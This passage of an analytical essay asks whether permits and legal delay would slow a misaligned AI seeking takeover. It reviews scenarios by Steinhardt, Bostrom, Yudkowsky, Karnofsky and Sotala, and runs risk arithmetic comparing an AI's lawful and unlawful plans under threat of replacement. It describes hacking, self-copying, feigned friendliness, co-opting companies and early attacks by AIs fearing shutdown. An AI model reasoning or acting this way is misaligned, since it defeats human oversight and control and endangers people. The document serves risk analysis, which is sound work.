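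Someone already holds most of the permissions that institutions grant. Existing data centres have grid connections and existing drug companies have licences, so an AI that can hire, deceive or hack a holder can use its permissions without waiting for new ones. A permit requirement also does little to constrain an AI that can deter enforcement.

Legal delay can rule out a plan, rather than just slow it down, when an AI has a deadline. If a plan must succeed within a year but needs a permit that takes four years, the AI has to choose another plan or give up.

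Even when all four conditions hold, waiting for approval does not delay the AI if it must wait even longer for something else over the same period, such as a delivery of electrical transformers.

### Exposure and deadlines

Two risks affect the choice between a slow lawful plan and a fast unlawful one. One is the monthly exposure risk, h. The other is the monthly chance, g, that the AI will lose its position anyway, for example because its developer replaces it or a rival AI moves first. If both stay constant, a plan that takes T months survives with probability

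exp(−(h + g)T),

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This is nearly the same as multiplying the monthly chances of survival, as in the earlier server example, but it lets us simply add the two risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for the danger that people lose control of AI during a period of rapid progress. There, a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means an 11% probability of catastrophe.

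In a made-up example, a lawful plan takes 24 months with an exposure risk of 0.5% a month, and an unlawful plan takes 6 months with an exposure risk of 5%.

| Monthly risk of replacement or shutdown (g) | Lawful plan survives | Unlawful plan survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 74% |
| 1% | 70% | 70% |
| 5% | 27% | 55% |

The unlawful plan carries ten times the risk of exposure each month but takes a quarter of the time, so its total exposure risk is about two and a half times as large. If the AI faces no risk of being replaced, exposure is the only risk that matters, and the lawful plan is safer. But the monthly risk of replacement is the same under either plan, so the lawful plan's total replacement risk is about four times as large. The two plans are equally safe when the risk of replacement is 1% a month.

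The same numbers show how much legal delay the AI would accept. If nothing threatened to replace it, the lawful plan could take up to 60 months and still be at least as safe as the six-month crime. With a 5% monthly risk of replacement, the limit would be about 11 months. If a slower permit office stretched the lawful plan from 10 months to 22, the AI would turn to crime in the second of these two cases but not the first.

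Legality is more useful in long plans because the AI also has to keep what it gains. If it must hold its servers for another 24 months at the same monthly risks, and there is no threat of replacement, the lawful plan survives 79% of the time and the unlawful one 22%. With a 5% monthly chance of replacement, those figures fall to 7% and 5%, so the lawful plan is still slightly better even under time pressure. An AI facing odds like these would probably look for a shorter plan than either.

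How soon an AI should expect to lose its position depends on how fast its successors arrive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adopts an AI Futures Project estimate that, at full speed, it would take 18 months to go from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If an AI began a 24-month lawful plan at the start of that period, far stronger AIs would exist by the time it finished. If it expected to keep its position for 18 months on average, its risk of losing that position would be about 5.6% per month.

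The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that an AI that does not age could spend decades earning trust, until people depended on it for infrastructure, security and important decisions. He thinks this would involve little risk for the AI, but that is true only if the monthly risk of failure is very low. At a total risk of 0.5% a month, a 20-year plan has only a 30% chance of surviving. For an 80% chance, the risk would have to be below 0.1% a month. An AI that had not yet done anything wrong might keep the risk that low, since investigators would have nothing to find except its intentions.

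The formula leaves out several things that could reverse its results. For example, some risk comes from particular acts, however long they take. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* draws a similar distinction for AI companies between the danger of using a powerful model, which builds up each month, and the danger of training a stronger one, which builds up with each gain in capability. If all the exposure in the unlawful plan came from ten break-ins, doing them in three months instead of six would not make discovery less likely.

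The rates may also change during the plan, because an AI that improves might hide better or alarm people more. Unlike a constant risk, a known deadline rules out any plan that needs more time. If a developer will delete the AI after 12 months, a 24-month plan has no chance, however low its exposure.

The two risks are also connected. In Saklakov's model, humans may attempt a shutdown because they see misbehaviour or because they feel threatened, so one exposed theft could endanger AIs that had nothing to do with it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma much like the one Salib and Goldstein model. An AI in this dilemma has a reason to hurry, and its haste gives humans more reason to shut it down. The paper adds that experts disagree about whether we would detect a misaligned AI before it was in charge, so any figure for h is a guess.

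### Plans that need only computers

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt has written four catastrophe scenarios about an imagined AI model from around 2030. It hacks and persuades better than any human, thinks five times as fast, and plans about as well as people do. In one scenario, a user leaves the model collecting facts about physics for several weeks. Gathering information becomes its overriding aim, and it breaks into other computers to run more copies of itself. It then predicts that people will try to shut it down, so it attacks power grids, communications and defence systems first.

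In another scenario, a government uses AI for a cyberattack on a limited target. Some copies lose the restrictions on where they may spread, and they infect a large share of the world's computers and phones.

The AIs in these two stories never wait for approval. They need computers that other people have already bought and connected, and they need to stay hidden only briefly. Their obstacles are technical. Steinhardt assumes that the largest data centres are too well guarded, so his information-gathering AI runs thousands of copies instead of millions. Engineers he consulted estimated that a large model spread across household machines would run about a thousand times less efficiently than on specialised chips. The law could slow such an AI only indirectly, for instance by requiring smaller data centres to improve their security.

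An AI that can disrupt a system may still be unable to run it. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a 2014 online discussion started by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a comparison with the computer worm Stuxnet, which reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Its makers could not have used it to run the Iranian programme and build weapons for themselves. Steinhardt likewise concedes that his information-gathering AI would not obviously defeat humanity. Hacking alone would not keep an army of drones in fuel and spare parts for years, because the AI would need physical goods from suppliers.

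Steinhardt ranks one slower scenario among his more plausible ones. Competing companies let AIs make their business decisions, and one AI sets out to eliminate all the competitors. Over months or years it develops cheap household robots with a hidden military use, and people buy hundreds of millions of them. The plan requires factory permits and product approvals, but the company applies for them in the ordinary way while engineers are developing the robots. The approvals delay the plan only if they take longer than the rest of the work.

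### Ordering from existing laboratories

MIRI's request for takeover mechanisms quotes a scenario by Yudkowsky in which a superintelligence works out how to design molecules that do what it wants. It orders them from commercial laboratories and gets somebody to combine them through payment, blackmail or deception. The AI uses the resulting crude machine to build better ones, until it has manufacturing technology of its own.

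Legal delay does not bind in this scenario because the laboratories already have their equipment and any licences they need. As early as 2014, some promised delivery within 72 hours. By the time the authorities understood what was happening, the AI might be strong enough to ignore them.

The plan is fast mainly because it assumes the AI can get its designs right with very few experiments. Critics in the same discussion complained that a story can assume whatever technology it needs. Steinhardt avoided this assumption in his own scenarios because laboratories that design new organisms took years to build up and depend on practical skills that are hard to write down. If the AI needed 100 rounds of orders, each based on the results of the last, deliveries alone would take 300 days at three days a round. That delay would come from chemistry rather than the law, though it would give people more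 time to notice.

A legal requirement to check orders could change this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They discuss human attackers, who also need materials, equipment and practical skill, but an AI without its own laboratory would face the same checks. A four-day check on each of 100 consecutive orders would add more than a year. The checks would also give screeners 100 chances to ask what the customer was making, which might matter more than the delay.

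### Secret preparation before open action

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a takeover that begins in secret and ends in the open. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group summary, researchers first build an AI that keeps getting better at improving itself until its abilities grow explosively. The AI then makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes human control. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

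Permits are irrelevant once the AI acts openly, because by then it no longer fears enforcement. They could matter while it prepares in secret, depending on what it needs. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help, including hacking, social manipulation, technology research and economic productivity. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could hack or persuade this well could take computers, win over their owners, or get control of companies that already had permits. Under Bostrom's assumptions, legal delay would therefore slow the AI very little.

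In a review of the book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether so much intelligence would bring so much power. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't control the lives of mice, and Davis asks whether a supercomputer might stand in the same relation to us. If he is right, even a brilliant AI would need a lot of help from suppliers, factories and officials, so their delays would affect it more.

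A participant in the MIRI discussion suggests that the AI could spend the secret stage running a very successful business, accepting slow progress because it would expect people to destroy it if they found out what it was. Another participant replies that competition law would stop one company from controlling much of the world's resources. This participant also argues that a chief executive has authority only within a defined role, and can negotiate a merger but not order staff to start making weapons.

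The objection from competition law is fairly weak, since an AI might need much less than a monopoly. The limit on a chief executive's authority is more serious. An AI could use a company to collect money, computers and buildings, but the company's staff would probably refuse to take part in an attack. Legal delay could therefore bind during the years the AI spent collecting these resources, as long as no rival was about to move first. The AI would still need machines or crime to carry out the attack.

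### Factories built by AIs of human ability

Karnofsky's scenario is harder to carry out without approvals because its AIs want protected sites for their servers and factories. These AIs have roughly human abilities, so they cannot count on inventing a machine that makes factories unnecessary. They would probably be what Salib and Goldstein call moderate-power AIs, able to fight humanity but not sure of winning.

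One critic of Karnofsky, discussing a scenario set around 2036, doubts that hundreds of millions of AI researchers could quickly turn their ideas into goods. Somebody has to build and improve prototypes, find parts, run trials, get approval and sell the product, while competitors lobby regulators to obstruct it. New medicines take about 10 to 15 years to reach patients, and some energy technologies take decades, although a phone app may take only weeks.

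The critic also expects the first company or country with human-level AI to lose its monopoly within six months to two years. A grid connection that took four years would then come too late for an AI that feared its rivals. If the AI's plan relied on building new factories on the open market, slow approvals would rule it out unless the AI could find existing factories or a government willing to lift the rules.

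The critic thinks government help is quite likely. Countries that feared a rival's AI might build fortified research sites with their own power supplies. They might also put AIs to work on mines, oil platforms and weapons, which bring benefits sooner than most scientific research. The AIs would then get their protected site without deceiving anyone about who owned it, and the government would decide how long approvals took.

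Some of the delay is practical rather than legal. The critic points out that a manager who suddenly received a million workers would first have to write job descriptions and create a hierarchy. Copies of one AI might organise themselves faster than people, but they would still have to wait for parts. Money is a smaller obstacle because a company could borrow against valuable designs before it had anything to sell.

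The scenario meets the test better than any other if the AIs have no impatient rivals and no government sponsor. They need land, power and machinery they cannot hide, and they cannot yet resist the police. They might still avoid the wait by using existing factories. An AI that already managed production for a car company, for example, could do a good deal of preparation there, as long as the factory did not have to make anything the staff would question.

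### Do institutions slow an AI that ignores them?

The critic's point about medicines is part of a broader argument that human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. They reject what they call technological determinism, the view that a superintelligence would remove every bottleneck. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They do not treat such delays as fixed, and ask how drug testing could become faster.

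The argument about legal delay concerns people and organisations that adopt AI, and adoption requires their consent. A hospital can refuse to buy an AI system it distrusts, but refusing does not stop an AI from breaking into its computers.

Kapoor and Narayanan make this distinction themselves in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They predict that AI will change the job market slowly because organisations take time to adopt it. An attacker does not have to wait for that, so their view of misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They have human attackers in mind, but the reasoning applies equally to an AI acting for itself. The argument about institutions therefore gives no reason to expect permits to slow the intrusions Steinhardt describes.

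Slow institutions could even help the AI by delaying defenders without delaying the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and they partly blame the lack of investment on the American government's difficulty with ordinary policymaking. An AI that found a weakness in a hospital's software could exploit it until the hospital approved and installed a fix.

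The argument applies much better to plans that depend on willing adoption, such as the sale of Steinhardt's robots or the gradual handover of decisions to AI. But people may adopt AI faster than their institutions do. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It argues that this use has mostly bypassed institutions. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. The AI Futures Project thinks the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users and hardly at all on the cautious ones.

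Kapoor and Narayanan argued that such figures exaggerate how much people rely on AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This is a good reason to expect modest effects on the economy, but it is less reassuring about a takeover, because an AI might need only a few users in influential positions. In the reply's example, a government official could get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

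The AI Futures Project admits that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories. It thinks a superintelligence could overcome these barriers, partly by persuading officials to cut red tape. So both sides expect physical production to be slower than the spread of software, but they disagree about how much slower once AI is helping with the engineering and paperwork.

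### Many routes, and rivals who may act first

Most of these scenarios follow a single AI along a single path. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Kaj Sotala (2018) warns against relying on one story, because critics can rightly object that it has too many specific details. He instead considers separately how each part of a scenario could vary. An AI might be superintelligent or only very good at something dangerous, such as cyberwarfare or manipulating people. It might escape, or its owners might release it for profit, out of conviction, because they trust it, or in desperation. There might be one AI or many.

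Legal delay can close some of these routes without closing the others. In a made-up example with five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 41%. If slow permits closed two of them, it would still be 27%. This calculation fits a world with many separate AIs better than one with a single AI, whose attempts would not be independent because people who discovered one would probably stop the rest.

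Permits hardly affect some of Sotala's routes to AI takeover. In one of his stories, Google follows the advice of an AI that is officially only an adviser, and the AI's code secretly sabotages other companies' AI projects. Google already has the data centres, money and legal standing. Another route resembles gradual disempowerment, which seldom requires a permit.

Rival AIs create a deadline. Suppose two AIs could each take over if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to act first. Sotala concludes that an AI might attack with only a slim chance of success if waiting would make its chances even worse.

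Legal delay could contribute to an AI attacking early, when it will probably fail. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an AI has a 10% chance of taking over if it acts now and a 60% chance after 24 months of lawful preparation. Leaving aside the risk of discovery, suppose also that each month there is a 5% chance that a rival or a replacement ends its plans. The AI then has about a 30% chance of lasting the 24 months, which gives it about an 18% chance of taking over if it waits, so waiting is better. If the monthly risk is 10%, waiting gives it only about a 5% chance, so it does better to attack at once.

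If the monthly risk stays at 5% but slower permits extend the preparation from 24 to 36 months, waiting gives the AI slightly less than a 10% chance of taking over, so it again does better to attack at once. The slower permits have a real benefit, since they cut the AI's chance of taking over from 18% to 10%. But they also lead it to attack immediately, when otherwise it might never have attacked.

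A failed attempt could still be terrible. Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough power to threaten human society with a catastrophe, meaning one that could kill ten million people or more. An AI might have that much power long before it could take over. He adds that the turmoil after such a catastrophe could make it harder to contain the next AI. A smaller failure might instead alert people in time. Some of these AIs might only be trying to get free of their developers and protect themselves from stronger AIs, rather than to rule.

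The table applies the test to the scenarios in this section.

| Scenario | What the AI must obtain | Fastest route | Does legal delay bind? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's intrusions | Computers and access to networks | Hacking | No | A need to run factories or supply an army for years |
| Steinhardt's household robots | Factories, product approvals and buyers | A company's ordinary business | Only if approvals take longer than design and production | Stricter safety checks, or a rival about to act |
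| Orders from laboratories | Custom molecules and a human helper | Laboratories that already exist | No | Compulsory checks on every order |
| Bostrom's secret preparation | Computers, money and eventually military force | Hacking, persuasion or buying companies | Rarely | Intelligence that brings less power than Bostrom assumes |
| Yampolskiy's patient AI | Trust, and people who depend on it | Decades of useful work | Rarely, because the AI can apply for everything early | A rising risk of replacement |
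| Human-level AIs with factories | Land, power, machinery and parts | Existing factories or a government project | Yes for new private factories, and a close rival makes them useless | Waived rules, or an AI strong enough to deter enforcement |
| Sotala's gradual takeover | Decisions that people now make | Voluntary adoption | Rarely | A law requiring approval before AI replaces human decision-makers |
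| Sotala's desperate AIs | Enough power to do great damage | Immediate attack | No, though longer delays make such attacks more likely | Fewer rivals, or less fear of replacement |
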